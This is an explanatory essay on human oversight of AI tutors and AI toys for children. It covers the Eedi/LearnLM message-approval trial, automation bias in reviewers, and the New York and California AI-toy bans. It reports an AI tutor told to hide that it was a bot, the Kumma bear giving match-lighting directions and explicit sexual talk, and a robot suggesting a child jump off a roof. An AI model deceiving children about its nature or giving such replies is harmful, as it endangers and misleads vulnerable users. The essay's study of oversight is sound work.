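Tests can't cover everything, so teachers also need to see what happens in class. In the Washington pilot, they could open any pupil's conversation. A dashboard showed which pupils had started and which had finished, when each was last active and how many messages each had sent. A pupil could call the teacher into the conversation by typing "@", and the teacher could get a summary with one click. Teachers told Liu and colleagues that they could hardly run the activity without such signals.

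These signals mostly describe the pupils, though, and don't show whether the bot is following the teacher's instructions. If it hands out answers, the dashboard may show a class that is finishing quickly, which looks like good news. To check the bot, she has to read the conversations or trust a software-generated summary.

Reading the conversations takes time. They averaged 23 messages each, so a class of thirty would produce about 700 messages in a single activity. Some teachers found that they had to read them anyway. The Teaching Aide followed the teachers' rule and refused to give pupils the answer, but a few got it from ChatGPT, which the teachers didn't control, and pasted it in.

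The workshop teachers Riahi and colleagues interviewed wanted software to sort the conversations. One preferred a flag on urgent cases to "having to check each individual one". This would save hours, but the software would influence which pupils get the teacher's attention. She would rarely look at the conversations it hadn't flagged. She could open a few of those at random each week, and if she kept finding problems in them, she would know not to rely on the flags.

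Another teacher at the workshops worried that parents wouldn't want teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times". This objection is stronger for a Monday check-in about feelings than for work on fractions, which few pupils will mind a teacher reading. In a check-in, a pupil may write things she wouldn't say in front of the class, and she may stop if she learns that her teacher reads them. But if nobody reads them, nobody will notice when she writes that she is afraid to go home, or when the bot answers her badly.

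A flag could alert the teacher to that conversation within minutes, but the pupil would already have read the bot's reply. The teacher can set another fractions problem if the bot gave away the answer, but a frightened child whom the bot told to keep quiet about what happens at home may have taken that advice before the teacher gets there.

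## A tutor approves each message before the pupil sees it

Message approval means that a person must accept or edit each AI draft before the child receives it. This lets a tutor stop bad advice instead of finding it later in a transcript. In a 2025 trial, experienced teachers checked every message that an AI maths tutor drafted for pupils aged 13 to 15. Google ran the trial with Eedi, a British company whose maths platform hundreds of secondary schools use, and their joint LearnLM team reported it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

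### Help after a wrong answer

Each of Eedi's multiple-choice questions has one right answer and three wrong ones, and Eedi links each wrong one to a particular misconception. A pupil who thinks 0.35 is larger than 0.6, for instance, may be comparing 35 with 6. In the trial, a pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received help with that mistake and then tried the question again.

The 165 pupils came from five UK schools. For seven weeks, 91 of them got a prewritten hint after a mistake, while the other 74 got a text chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether the tutor would write the messages herself or check drafts from LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching. The same pupil could therefore have both kinds of chat, which made the comparison fairer with so few pupils but meant the trial couldn't show the effect of several months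 with only one kind of tutoring.

Seventeen tutors, all qualified teachers, did both jobs. They had to revise each LearnLM draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves.

People had made many of the decisions before a tutor saw any draft. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception. Its instructions were to write short messages, ask one question at a time, withhold the answer and let the pupil go if she asked to leave. It was also instructed to hide that it was a bot, and given a sample reply for rude pupils that included "you are speaking to a real person!" The researchers had told pupils that tutors might use AI, and a tutor approved every message, so that claim was arguably true, but it would be false if a school used the same instructions without a tutor.

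### How much the pupils learned

| Share of pupils' attempts that succeeded | Prewritten hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM drafts, tutor approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the same unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

These figures are adjusted for each pupil's performance before the trial. Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the hints at getting pupils to correct a mistake, and they differed little from each other.

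The bottom row drew most of the attention because it suggests that pupils could use what they had learned on a new kind of problem. The supervised AI did 5.5 percentage points better than a human tutor alone. Given the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a 1.4-point disadvantage for the supervised AI and a 12.4-point advantage (the 95% credible interval). Under the same model, the probability that the supervised AI was better at all is 93.6%. That is encouraging, but the comparison rests on 328 supervised chats and 376 with a human tutor alone, and 5.5 points in 328 chats is about 18 more correct answers.

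Each of those answers was also to a single multiple-choice question on the same day, so a pupil could do better on it and still remember nothing by the next month.

If the difference is real, it may be because LearnLM kept asking pupils to examine their own reasoning, whereas the human tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it quickly. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Craig Barton attributes this hypothesis to Bibi Groot, his colleague at Eedi. One tutor said that LearnLM gave the kind of feedback they would give if they had more time.

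Groot said in Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) that pupils had longer conversations, on average, in the supervised chats. A simpler explanation for the results may therefore be that pupils benefit from longer help, whoever drafts it. However, some tutors picked up questioning techniques from LearnLM, and if they used these in their own chats, the trial would have understated LearnLM's advantage.

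A second trial should give better evidence on learning. Eedi's *Launched* describes a trial with 1,525 pupils in ten schools, a twelve-week course and four arms: standard content without a tutor, a human tutor alone, and two versions of the AI tutor, one of which also gets information about the individual pupil. Each pupil stays in one arm, and the main outcome is an independent standardised maths test. Eedi promised the results for summer 2026, and Barton later expected them by September. A search did not find them.

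### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. The better-known figure of 76.4% also includes drafts where a tutor changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The median edit changed 59 characters, or about a dozen words.

About 44% of the edits concerned pace. When a pupil had found the right answer, LearnLM typically drafted a question about why it was right, and the tutor let the pupil move on instead. One tutor told the LearnLM team that pupils "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question. Another third of the edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and about a fifth changed its tone. One tutor replaced "Nearly!" with "Not quite!", which is less cheerful but more honest. Another liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no information about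 earlier chats.

The edits for pace complicate Groot's hypothesis. If persistent questioning is what helped pupils on the next topic, the tutors' most common edit removed some of it. The tutors may have been right to do so, since a fifteen-year-old who gives up on the chat learns nothing from the next question. But they may also have spared some pupils effort that would have helped them. We can't tell which from the trial, because pupils saw only the edited version of each draft the tutors changed, and nobody knows how they would have answered the original.

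### Nearly superfluous, or needed for a quarter of the messages

Stanford SCALE, a Stanford University initiative that reviews research on AI in schools, concludes from the trial in its *Research Notes* that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". On this reading, the tutors had little to do. They approved three-quarters of the drafts and found nothing harmful, and some of their edits were to emojis.

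The same figures can be read the opposite way, as showing that about one message in four needed a tutor to intervene. Eedi came closer to this reading in its press release, which described tutors protecting pupils from the AI's "blunt logic". The share of conversations affected is also higher than a quarter, because a conversation can contain several messages. If a chat had five drafts, each with a 74.4% chance of going out unchanged, and edits fell at random, only 23% of such chats would need no edit. The real share is probably higher, because edits would cluster in difficult chats and towards the end, but many pupils must have received at least one message that a tutor had altered.

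If the tutors had checked messages written by their own colleagues, they would surely have changed some of those too, since teachers differ over emojis and over how long to press a pupil. An edit therefore doesn't always mean that something was wrong with the draft, although both readings depend on that assumption. Without an edit rate for colleagues' messages, we don't know how much of the 25.6% reflects faults in LearnLM rather than the tutors' taste. The rate also counts every edited message equally, whether the tutor deleted an emoji or corrected a sum.

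The safety audit is a better guide to serious faults, but it covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. Tutors reviewed these after the trial and found no harmful content and five errors, which the LearnLM team report as 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. The audit would not have found a mistake in a draft that a tutor had approved unchanged.

The five errors were mostly small. In three, LearnLM got a detail of the problem or the pupil's answer wrong, such as telling a pupil she had chosen "Certain" when she had chosen "Impossible". A fourth draft contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle". The fifth gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor corrected to 3. That edit changed a single character, so the draft counts among the 76.4% approved with "minimal" changes.

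Even if none of the 3,617 drafts was harmful, the sample is too small to rule out rare failures. If the drafts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,200 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a million messages would include about 830 harmful ones. A pupil who has just got a maths question wrong also has little reason to mention a father who shouts, so a low rate of harmful drafts in maths tutoring doesn't tell us much about the rate in conversations about a storybook.

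### Tutors who approve by habit

A tutor who has approved fifty good drafts in a row may not read the next one properly. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when they should have checked it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from about 80% to about 20%.

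A scan is much harder to judge than the highest common factor of 6 and 9, so we shouldn't expect maths tutors to do as badly. But experience reduced the effect without removing it, which matters for a trial that relied on experienced teachers. Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, also cite research in which teachers struggled to find mistakes in maths problems written by LLMs. They warn that putting a teacher in the loop doesn't guarantee that she will monitor the output, or do so effectively.

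The Eedi tutors seem to have at least looked at the drafts before approving them, since they deleted emojis from some. But a tutor can spot an emoji at a glance, and would have to go back to the pupil's answer to notice that she chose "Impossible". The tutors also had very little practice at catching errors. Each reviewed about 213 drafts on average, but there were only five known errors among all seventeen tutors, so at least twelve tutors never caught one.

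This problem gets worse as models improve. If errors become ten times rarer, tutors will have even less reason to expect one and may miss a larger share of those that remain. Fewer errors could still reach pupils, which is what matters most to them, but the tutor's check would add less protection than the school believes.

A school could measure how reliably a tutor catches mistakes by occasionally giving her a draft with a deliberate error, which the software would block even if she approved it. If she caught 19 out of 20, the school would have good reason to trust her approvals, but if she caught only eight, it would need to give her fewer chats at once or a different task.

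Asking the tutor to choose a message, rather than just approve one, may also help. Tutor CoPilot, a system from Stanford, offers three suggestions, and the tutor can choose one, edit it or ask for new ones. She can't just press "approve", although she could get into the habit of taking the top one. Stanford SCALE describe a trial with 1,000 elementary school pupils in which those whose tutors had the system were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was up to nine points with lower-rated and less experienced tutors, who may also be the least able to recognise a bad suggestion.

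### What would happen without the tutor

Researchers could find out whether approval is necessary only by letting LearnLM's drafts go straight to some pupils. The 2025 trial did not do this, and neither does the second trial, in which tutors review every message in both AI arms. The 66.2% is therefore a result for LearnLM combined with a qualified teacher, not for LearnLM alone.

The approval rate doesn't show how LearnLM would have done without a tutor. When a tutor edited a message, the pupil replied to the edited version, and LearnLM wrote its next draft in response to that reply. Its drafts therefore came from conversations that a tutor had already corrected where needed. Suppose a pupil has solved the problem and wants to leave, but LearnLM drafts another question. The tutor edits the draft to let her go, and the chat ends with one edit on record. Without the tutor, LearnLM might have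 asked her three more questions and annoyed her more with each one.

Unsupervised drafts might also have done better than the approved ones, if the extra questions helped pupils learn. Evidence from other AI tutors doesn't show whether they would have. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for people preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate study, and found equivalent gains. The AI tutors taught live, apparently without anyone approving their messages, but people preparing for that test are normally adults with a strong reason to keep going. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports a study that favoured human teachers, although the difference in pupils' improvement was reportedly not statistically significant.

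*Teaching Robots Social Autonomy from in Situ Human Guidance* (2019), an older study by Emmanuel Senft, Tony Belpaeme and colleagues, did include the missing comparison. A small robot accompanied children as they played a touchscreen game about food chains. At first, a human supervisor chose the robot's actions. The robot learned from these choices and began to propose actions, which the supervisor could accept or reject, and it learned from those decisions too. It then ran without the supervisor for another group of children and behaved much as it had under supervision.

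This gives approval a different purpose, since the supervisor's corrections train the robot and she can gradually intervene less. Eedi could use the tutors' 926 edits in the same way, to teach an LLM when to stop questioning a pupil. But the Senft robot chose from a short list of actions, such as encouraging the child or reminding her of the rules. If it chose badly, the child might hear encouragement at an odd moment. An LLM trained on the tutors' edits can still write a sentence that nobody has corrected. It would also learn the tutors' mistakes, including any habit of ending the questioning too soon.

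Eedi wants to stop having tutors check every message. Barton describes a move towards having the AI run independently, with a person stepping in when software flags a conversation. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a trial of Eedi in 28 schools for the 2026–27 school year. In the trial, an AI dialogue opens after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. The registration doesn't mention approval of each message, but that doesn't rule it out.

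### The price of checking

After the 2025 trial, the LearnLM team ran a small simulation to see how many chats a tutor can handle at once. Six tutors worked while six others played pupils, starting a new chat every minute until the working tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left someone waiting for more than a minute. Tutors managed 3.5 chats at once when checking LearnLM's drafts, compared with 2.3 when writing everything themselves. Supervised chats took longer, at 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9. These figures work out to about 41 chats an hour for a tutor supervising the AI, compared with 35 for one working without it.

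At the average British rate for an online tutor, £35.29 an hour, the cost per chat fell by only 14%, from about £1.00 to £0.86. The AI cost less than half a penny per chat, so almost all of the £0.86 pays for the person checking it. A company could cut its running costs by more than 99% by dropping the check, so it would be strongly tempted to treat the approval rate as proof that nobody needs to check.

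The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that tutors work all day at the load that made them press "HELP". If each chat has five drafts, a tutor handling 41 chats an hour has about 17 seconds per draft, including the time to read what the pupil wrote. In a quiet moment, a tutor can judge a one-line message in that time, but people start approving by habit at that sort of pace.

Checking could still be affordable. The British government wants AI tutoring to reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year in England, and Eedi is one of six companies that each received £300,000 to develop tools for it, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*. If every one of those pupils had thirty short chats a year, approval at 86p a chat would cost about £11.6 million, or £26 per pupil, which is less than the price of an hour with a private tutor.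 It would also take about 330,000 hours of tutors' time, most of it during the school day. In *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, Chantler-Hicks (2026) reported that it was unclear how much human tutors would be involved.

Checking takes much longer when a teacher has to tailor material to individual pupils. Walkington and colleagues watched seven American middle school teachers use ChatGPT to rewrite maths problems around their pupils' interests, such as sport or food. The teachers did this before lessons, so no pupil was waiting. They produced 143 problems, each of which took an average of four minutes and about four prompts.

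Most of the teachers' changes drew on knowledge of children or of the world. They swapped in brands and celebrities that twelve-year-olds would recognise. When ChatGPT wrote a problem about children buying curtain rods, a teacher asked for something children would really buy, and ChatGPT changed the rods to posters. Teachers also objected to problems that involved half a coin or a driver breaking the speed limit. Occasionally they caught something more serious, such as a problem that tracked a person's weight, which a pupil with an eating disorder might have read. A check for mathematical accuracy would not have caught it.

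The pupils were still often unimpressed. In written comments, 243 implied that a problem was uninteresting and 163 that it was interesting. Many wanted problems that matched their own tastes more closely, but a singer one pupil loves can make another skip the question, so a teacher can't satisfy both with one version. The researchers had hoped for four versions of each problem but soon saw that this was unworkable, because at four minutes per version, a ten-problem assignment would take 160 minutes. A separate version of each problem for each of thirty pupils would take 20 hours.

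The teachers' work was useful, but each version added to the time it took. They could have written a general rule, such as one against problems involving body weight, and let an LLM adapt the problems within it. That would have saved the 20 hours, but a rule covers only what the teacher thought of beforehand, which may not have included curtain rods.

### When the child is speaking

A pupil who types expects a short wait, which gives the tutor time to look at another pupil's chat. Six-year-old Mina, talking to a robot about a goose, would expect an answer almost at once. Even ten seconds was too long for the children who tried the early version of ELLA.

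A supervisor could just about approve a spoken reply within that time. Reading a ten-word sentence silently takes two or three seconds, and deciding on it takes at least another. The robot could cover the gap by saying "Hmm, let me think." Editing would take longer. The median edit in the Eedi trial was 59 characters, which takes about 18 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. The supervisor could therefore accept or reject a line but seldom improve it, even though editing was what the Eedi tutors did most often when they disliked a draft.

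She would also have to listen to Mina, because if the software made a transcription error, the LLM's reply could look sensible but answer something Mina never said. Nobody can follow three children's speech at once the way a tutor follows three chats. With one supervisor per child, a five-minute talk would cost nearly £3 in wages at the rate above, and the supervisor might as well speak through the robot herself.

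Designers could require approval only for the replies that need it most. The robot might speak prepared lines by itself and send an adult a reply drafted during the conversation only when the child mentions home, an injury or a secret. While the adult reads the draft, the robot could say, "Thank you for telling me. I'm going to ask your teacher to come and talk to us." One adult could then supervise several robots, as long as two children didn't need her at the same time. But the software would have to transcribe the children's speech correctly and recognise which remarks need an adult's attention.

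## AI toys and the bans in New York and California

An AI toy uses an LLM, usually over the internet, to hold open conversations with a child. Nobody reviews its replies in advance as the Eedi tutors did, and no teacher has chosen a goal for the conversation. The parent may not be listening either. That leaves the companies that make the toy and supply its LLM to decide what it says. In autumn 2026 the governors of California and New York signed laws that stop the sale of many such toys for several years.

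### Who shaped the words of a talking bear

Kumma, a plush bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, cost about $99 and talked through a built-in speaker. By default, its replies came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose LLM. FoloToy chose the model, gave it the role of a cuddly bear and sold the toy for children. OpenAI's training determined much of what the bear would discuss or refuse to discuss. Conversations were open-ended, with no planned order of turns, so each one developed from what the child and the LLM said.

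In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had told its testers where to find knives and matches, and how to light a match. In longer conversations, after the testers raised the subject of sex, the bear discussed it in explicit detail and brought up sexual practices they hadn't mentioned.

The answers about matches are less strange given that the model was built for adults, who should get an answer when they ask where people keep matches. According to the Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Ciresi proposes moratorium on AI chatbots in children’s toys*, most large AI platforms set a minimum age and require a parent's consent, and their developers admit that the tools may generate content unsuitable for children. A toy bypasses these age limits, even if nobody intends it to, because the AI supplier's customer is the toy company and the four-year-old who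 talks to the toy never signs up with the platform.

Within days of the tests, FoloToy suspended sales and announced a safety audit, and OpenAI said it had suspended the developer for breaking its policies. Neither step required a law. OpenAI's suspension could also affect bears already in homes, because a bear that depends on an online model can stop talking when access is cut off, whereas a halt in sales affects only new buyers. But a toy company can often switch to another supplier. FoloToy was selling the bear again before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review and testing. FoloToy had chosen the model and the bear's role, and it also judged whether the repair was good enough, without needing the agreement of any parent, school or public body.

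### What adult testers can find out

On the day New York's governor signed the ban, Common Sense Media, which advises families about media and technology, released test results for five wi-fi toys marketed for learning and companionship. ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* reports that the toys could give replies unsuitable for a child's age and interact in ways that might undermine the child's relationships with family and friends.

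FOX 5 NY's *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* reports a speech in which Governor Kathy Hochul described one of the organisation's tests. A researcher told Miko 3, a small robot that dances, plays music and chats, that they liked jumping off high things. Hochul said the robot suggested jumping out of a window or off the roof.

 

Any five-year-old might say that she likes jumping off high things, but very few would name a sexual practice. Testing a robot with a remark that children do make gives better evidence of what they will hear, although we can't tell from one reply how often the robot answers that way.

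Adult testers look for failures on purpose, so their failure rate can't be used to estimate how often children's conversations go wrong. Suppose testers get explicit talk in three out of ten conversations that they steer towards sex, and that one in 5,000 children's conversations drifts that way. If 50,000 toys each held two conversations a day with children, about six of those 100,000 conversations would turn explicit. If only one in 500,000 drifted towards sex, a conversation would turn explicit about once every 17 days. Testers can measure how often a toy responds explicitly when steered, but measuring how often children's conversations drift towards sex would require a large number of real conversations, which only the toy companies are in a position to collect.

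The finding about family and friends is even harder to test with adults. A researcher can record that a toy begged her to stay, but not whether a lonely six-year-old would then turn down an invitation to play next door. Finding that out would take months with real children, some of whom would have to spend that time with a toy the researchers suspected of doing harm.

Common Sense Media recommends that children aged five and under avoid AI companion toys and that families be cautious about them for children aged six to twelve. ConsumerAffairs describes a separate survey in which about one in four American parents of children aged eight or under said they already had an AI toy or were considering one for the holidays. Because that figure includes parents who were only considering a toy, the share who own one could be much smaller.

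Parents who have bought an AI toy have few ways to check it. FOX 5 NY reports that many AI toys lack parental controls, according to studies the state cited. ConsumerAffairs suggests reading the privacy policy to see whether the company keeps recordings or transcripts and shares them. A transcript would at least let a parent read the conversation afterwards, as the teachers in Washington state could with the Teaching Aide.

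The transcript would have to be complete and accurate, but speech recognition could garble the child's half. The toy's half should be easier to get right, at least when the toy reads aloud text written by an LLM, because the company can save that text exactly. A parent who could read only the toy's half would still find the advice about the roof. Keeping any record is risky, because a file of everything a child has told her bear is valuable to the company and embarrassing if it leaks. A company could limit that risk by deleting each transcript after a week.

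### What the two laws prohibit

New York's ban appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amended bill S.9408-A. The ban takes effect on 22 February 2027, 90 days after Hochul signed it, according to Anews' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for 5 years* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the California law, which Senator Padilla introduced.

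| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 24 November 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| Starts | 22 February 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ends | Five years after it starts | 1 January 2031 |
| Toys for | Children of 12 and under | Children under 16 |
| Toy must contain | An "AI companion" | A "companion chatbot" |
| Acts it bans | Making, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing, selling | Making, selling, exchanging, possessing in order to sell, offering to a retailer |
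| Who can go to court | The attorney general | An injured person |
| Money at stake | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

The California text gives only the moratorium's end date. Under the state's usual rule, a new law takes effect on the first 1 January after at least 90 days have passed, so the moratorium starts on 1 January and lasts four years.

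The age limits differ because New York borrows its definition of a toy from federal law, which covers products that the manufacturer designs or intends for play by children aged twelve or under. California has its own definition, a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16". A talking figure for fourteen-year-olds could therefore be legal in New York and illegal in California. An earlier version of the California bill would have set the age limit at eighteen, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

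Neither law forbids a family to own or use a toy. The text bans possession only with intent to sell or exchange, though GovBuddy's summary mentions a ban on possession. Companies can keep selling the toys in New York through the 2026 holidays. Even after the ban starts, its list of forbidden acts won't include running the online service, so a child who gets an AI bear for Christmas can still talk with it in March, and the company can change the model behind it in the meantime. The ban doesn't mean that anyone has checked the toys families already own.

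The penalties also differ. In New York, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation without proving that a child was harmed. Keeping one bear on a store shelf for a week could bring a penalty of up to $105,000. The text doesn't make clear whether ten bears would count as one violation or ten.

The New York law also leaves some doubt about who is liable. It bans anyone from selling a chatbot toy, but its enforcement clause lets the attorney general act against an "operator", defined as someone who "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy". A shopkeeper who sells the toy arguably provides the companion inside it, but a court could decide that only the company running the service does. FOX 5 NY reported that it was unclear how, or whether, officials would inspect shops.

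California relies on the remedies in its existing companion chatbot law, which lets people who have suffered an injury sue. A child would have no reason to sue over a toy that nobody has bought, so New York's method looks better suited to keeping toys off the shelves.

### Two ways to draw the line

A law against AI toys has to separate them from dolls that say "Mama". New York does this by the relationship that the toy imitates. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), which the toy ban borrows, defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user, which can be platonic. It must do so in three ways:

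- It keeps information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and keep it going.
- It asks questions about emotions that nobody prompted and that go beyond a direct response.
- It sustains a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A toy must meet all three conditions to fall under the definition, because they are joined by "and". None of the conditions involves matches, knives or sex. The definition fits the concern of the bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), he compared the toys to a doll from an old television drama that takes advantage of a lonely child.

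Pennsylvania's pending House Bill 2637 would impose a three-year ban on the manufacture, distribution and sale of toys with AI chatbots. Its sponsor, Joe Ciresi, describes these as toys that use an internet connection, a microphone and a speaker to hold "real-time, dynamic conversations". By that description, the bill would cover a toy that generates its replies, even if it keeps no memory of the child from one day to the next, but not a toy that speaks only lines written in advance.

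California's definition falls somewhere in between. It describes a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by showing human features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. Because this definition depends on what the system can do, while New York's depends on what its makers designed it to do, a company that never planned for its bear to become a child's friend would have a better defence in New York.

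The difference is easiest to see with three machines that work in different ways. The table treats all three as toys, though it is doubtful that two of them are.

| | New York | Pennsylvania, as Ciresi describes the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma, an open conversation with an LLM | Covered if it has memory and is designed to ask about feelings | Covered |
| ELLA, a storyteller with live replies | Probably outside without memory of earlier sessions | Covered |
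| Leo, a scripted robot that remembers the child | Possibly covered | Outside |

Kumma is the kind of toy that lawmakers had in mind, but what the PIRG testers heard doesn't establish whether New York's ban would cover it. The attorney general would have to show that the bear kept information from one session to the next, asked unprompted questions about feelings and sustained a personal dialogue. Giving directions for lighting a match meets none of these three conditions.

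Companies and courts could disagree about the word "designed". An LLM may ask a child why she is sad even though nobody at the toy company told it to. The company could argue that it designed a talking bear and that the question was an accident of the model's training. A court might answer that putting a chatty LLM with a memory into a plush bear is designing a companion, even if the company's instructions don't tell the LLM to act as one. That reading seems better, because otherwise a company could avoid the ban by writing vaguer instructions.

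ELLA replies live, so it would come under Pennsylvania's test. Whether it counts as a companion in New York depends mostly on memory. It did ask a child an emotional question, about what made him feel brave. It also used each child's favourite themes, but a parent had supplied those before the robot arrived. New York's definition refers to information on earlier interactions or sessions "and user preferences", which suggests that a list of preferences alone isn't enough. If the designers let ELLA recall what a child had said the day before, it would come much closer to meeting the definition.

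Leo is the reverse, because it speaks only prepared lines and so has no generated conversation for Pennsylvania to stop. But Leo remembers each child and talks as if it had thought about them during the week. Whether it also asks unprompted questions about emotions depends on the script. "How did the ending make you feel?" is a normal question for a reading teacher, but a court would have to decide whether it goes beyond a direct response to the child under the definition.

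Leo would also have to be a system "using artificial intelligence". New York's definition is broad enough to cover software that makes predictions from what it perceives, which could include speech recognition. ConsumerAffairs is surely right that the definition excludes a doll that plays a recorded phrase when a button is pressed. Hello Barbie, which followed a script but remembered a child's answers, is harder to classify.

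Generated conversation can also be hard to define. A robot might use an LLM during the conversation only to choose among five replies that a person wrote. The risk of an unsuitable sentence would be low, and it would be reasonable to treat the robot as scripted. A lawmaker who wants that result should define generation in the law as composing the words.

A court would first have to decide whether Leo and ELLA are toys. Few people would call Leo's weekly talks about books play. ELLA is harder to classify, because a four-year-old listening to a story about ponies probably thinks she is playing. The same software sold in a plush owl would almost certainly be a toy. Companies will have a reason to call such products learning aids, but calling them that can't settle whether they are toys when children play with them.

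### What a company could change

New York and Pennsylvania draw lines that match different arguments for human control. New York's follows the argument from vulnerability, since it stops a company from building a friend for a child and profiting from her attachment. Pennsylvania stops toys from saying sentences nobody has read, which follows the argument from suitability. Hochul gave both reasons for the New York law, along with privacy. In the statement Anews quotes, she warned of inappropriate conversations and toys that manipulate children's feelings.

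The New York text may not achieve all of that. FoloToy or a competitor could remove a bear's memory, tell the LLM not to ask about feelings and try to sell it as a talking encyclopaedia. This would do children some good, because the company would store less about them and a bear that can't remember Mina's name from one day to the next is a less convincing best friend. But the same LLM would still answer her question about matches, and the toy could stay on sale without anyone testing those answers.

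In Pennsylvania, a company could go back to a script. The toy would then be very unlikely to produce the worst responses the testers found, such as directions for lighting a match, because a writer would have to include them deliberately. But a writer could still script the bear to say "I missed you" every afternoon and sulk when the child turns it off. The Japanese robot with its secrets also worked without an LLM.

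A law that covered both kinds of toy would close these gaps but would also ban more products that may be harmless or useful. Lawmakers could instead regulate what the toys say. The Toy Association's *AI in Toys State and Federal Updates* lists measures that prohibit sexually explicit content and restrict tactics such as fostering emotional attachment or encouraging a child to withdraw from her family. Such rules address the harms more directly but are harder to enforce, because an inspector can learn from the product description whether a toy has a memory, but would have to talk with it for hours to learn whether it encourages attachment.

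None of these distinctions depends on who set the goal of the conversation. New York exempts products such as customer service and office software, and California exempts some video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers, but neither law has an exception for a toy whose goal and limits a teacher has chosen. That is understandable, since legislators were regulating products sold in shops. But a school that wanted to use such a toy under supervision would find it as hard to buy as a parent who wanted one for a child's bedroom.

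### Study, or a ban first

The Toy Association, which represents toy companies, opposes moratoriums and favours studying the products' safety. Its state affairs director, Charlotte Hickcox, told Pennsylvania legislators in September 2026 that "a multi-year ban is not needed", according to the Altoona Mirror's *Panel weighs 3-year pause on sales of AI-enabled toys* (2026). She argued that the ban would also cover toys that pose no risk. The association has also drawn up safety guidelines for companies that make AI toys.

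Her complaint is stronger against Pennsylvania's definition than against New York's. Under Pennsylvania's, a toy that asks a child to name animals and generates one cheerful sentence about each would be a chatbot, though it would probably pose little danger. Some bad products don't show that all of them are bad, and a ban gives a careful company no way to prove that its toy is better. It also takes the toys away from children who might benefit from them, though there is little evidence of that benefit.

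The sponsors reply that safeguards should come first. Ciresi doesn't want children to serve as "real-time test subjects", and he says a pause would allow research and give government and industry time to agree on safeguards. Ted Lempert, president of the advocacy group Children Now, similarly argued in a California State Senate press release for the California bill, saying that standards should be in place before the toys reach children. The bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1. The Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association opposed it, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

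Most witnesses in Pennsylvania agreed with Ciresi. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said that children risk turning to AI instead of thinking for themselves, and relying on relationships with AI instead of with people. A paediatric surgeon from the University of Chicago called AI more powerful than social media because it is "built for attachment". These predictions deserve some weight because they come from people who know a lot about children, but the toys are too new for anyone to have studied a child who grew up with one.

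The California bill's author also cited the death of Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida who took his own life after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. The case is a serious reason to worry about simulated relationships, but it is weaker evidence about AI toys for young children. A five-year-old's attachment to a plush bear would take another form, and a young child's parents are more likely than a teenager's to be within earshot.

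The sponsors' case for studying AI toys before they are sold is the stronger one. If a company sells a toy first and studies it afterwards, the children who use it bear the risk while the company keeps the income. A delay of a few years would do most families little harm, since a child without a talking bear has other toys. The case for delay is weaker for a robot that gives a child language help she would not otherwise get, and it would make sense to allow supervised trials of such robots during the pause.

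But a pause is useful only if somebody does the research. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* originally included a section on a study by several state agencies. The amended version has no such section and expires after five years, when legislators may know little more than they did in 2026. California's law doesn't order a study either. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, another advocacy group, asked Pennsylvania's legislators to add a study to their bill, covering which AI models the toys use, how companies test them and what happens to children's data. Those would be good questions to begin with, because parents often can't find out which company's model their child's toy uses.

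The bans could make research harder, because neither text has an exception for scientific trials of toys with children. A university laboratory in New York that built twenty talking bears with memories and lent them to families might count as manufacturing and distributing chatbot toys. New York excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for "research or technical assistance", but this seems to mean software that helps people with research. The laboratory could argue that a prototype isn't a consumer product and therefore isn't a toy, and the attorney general might well take no action. It would be safer for the legislature to write an exception that requires parents' consent and an ethics committee's approval.

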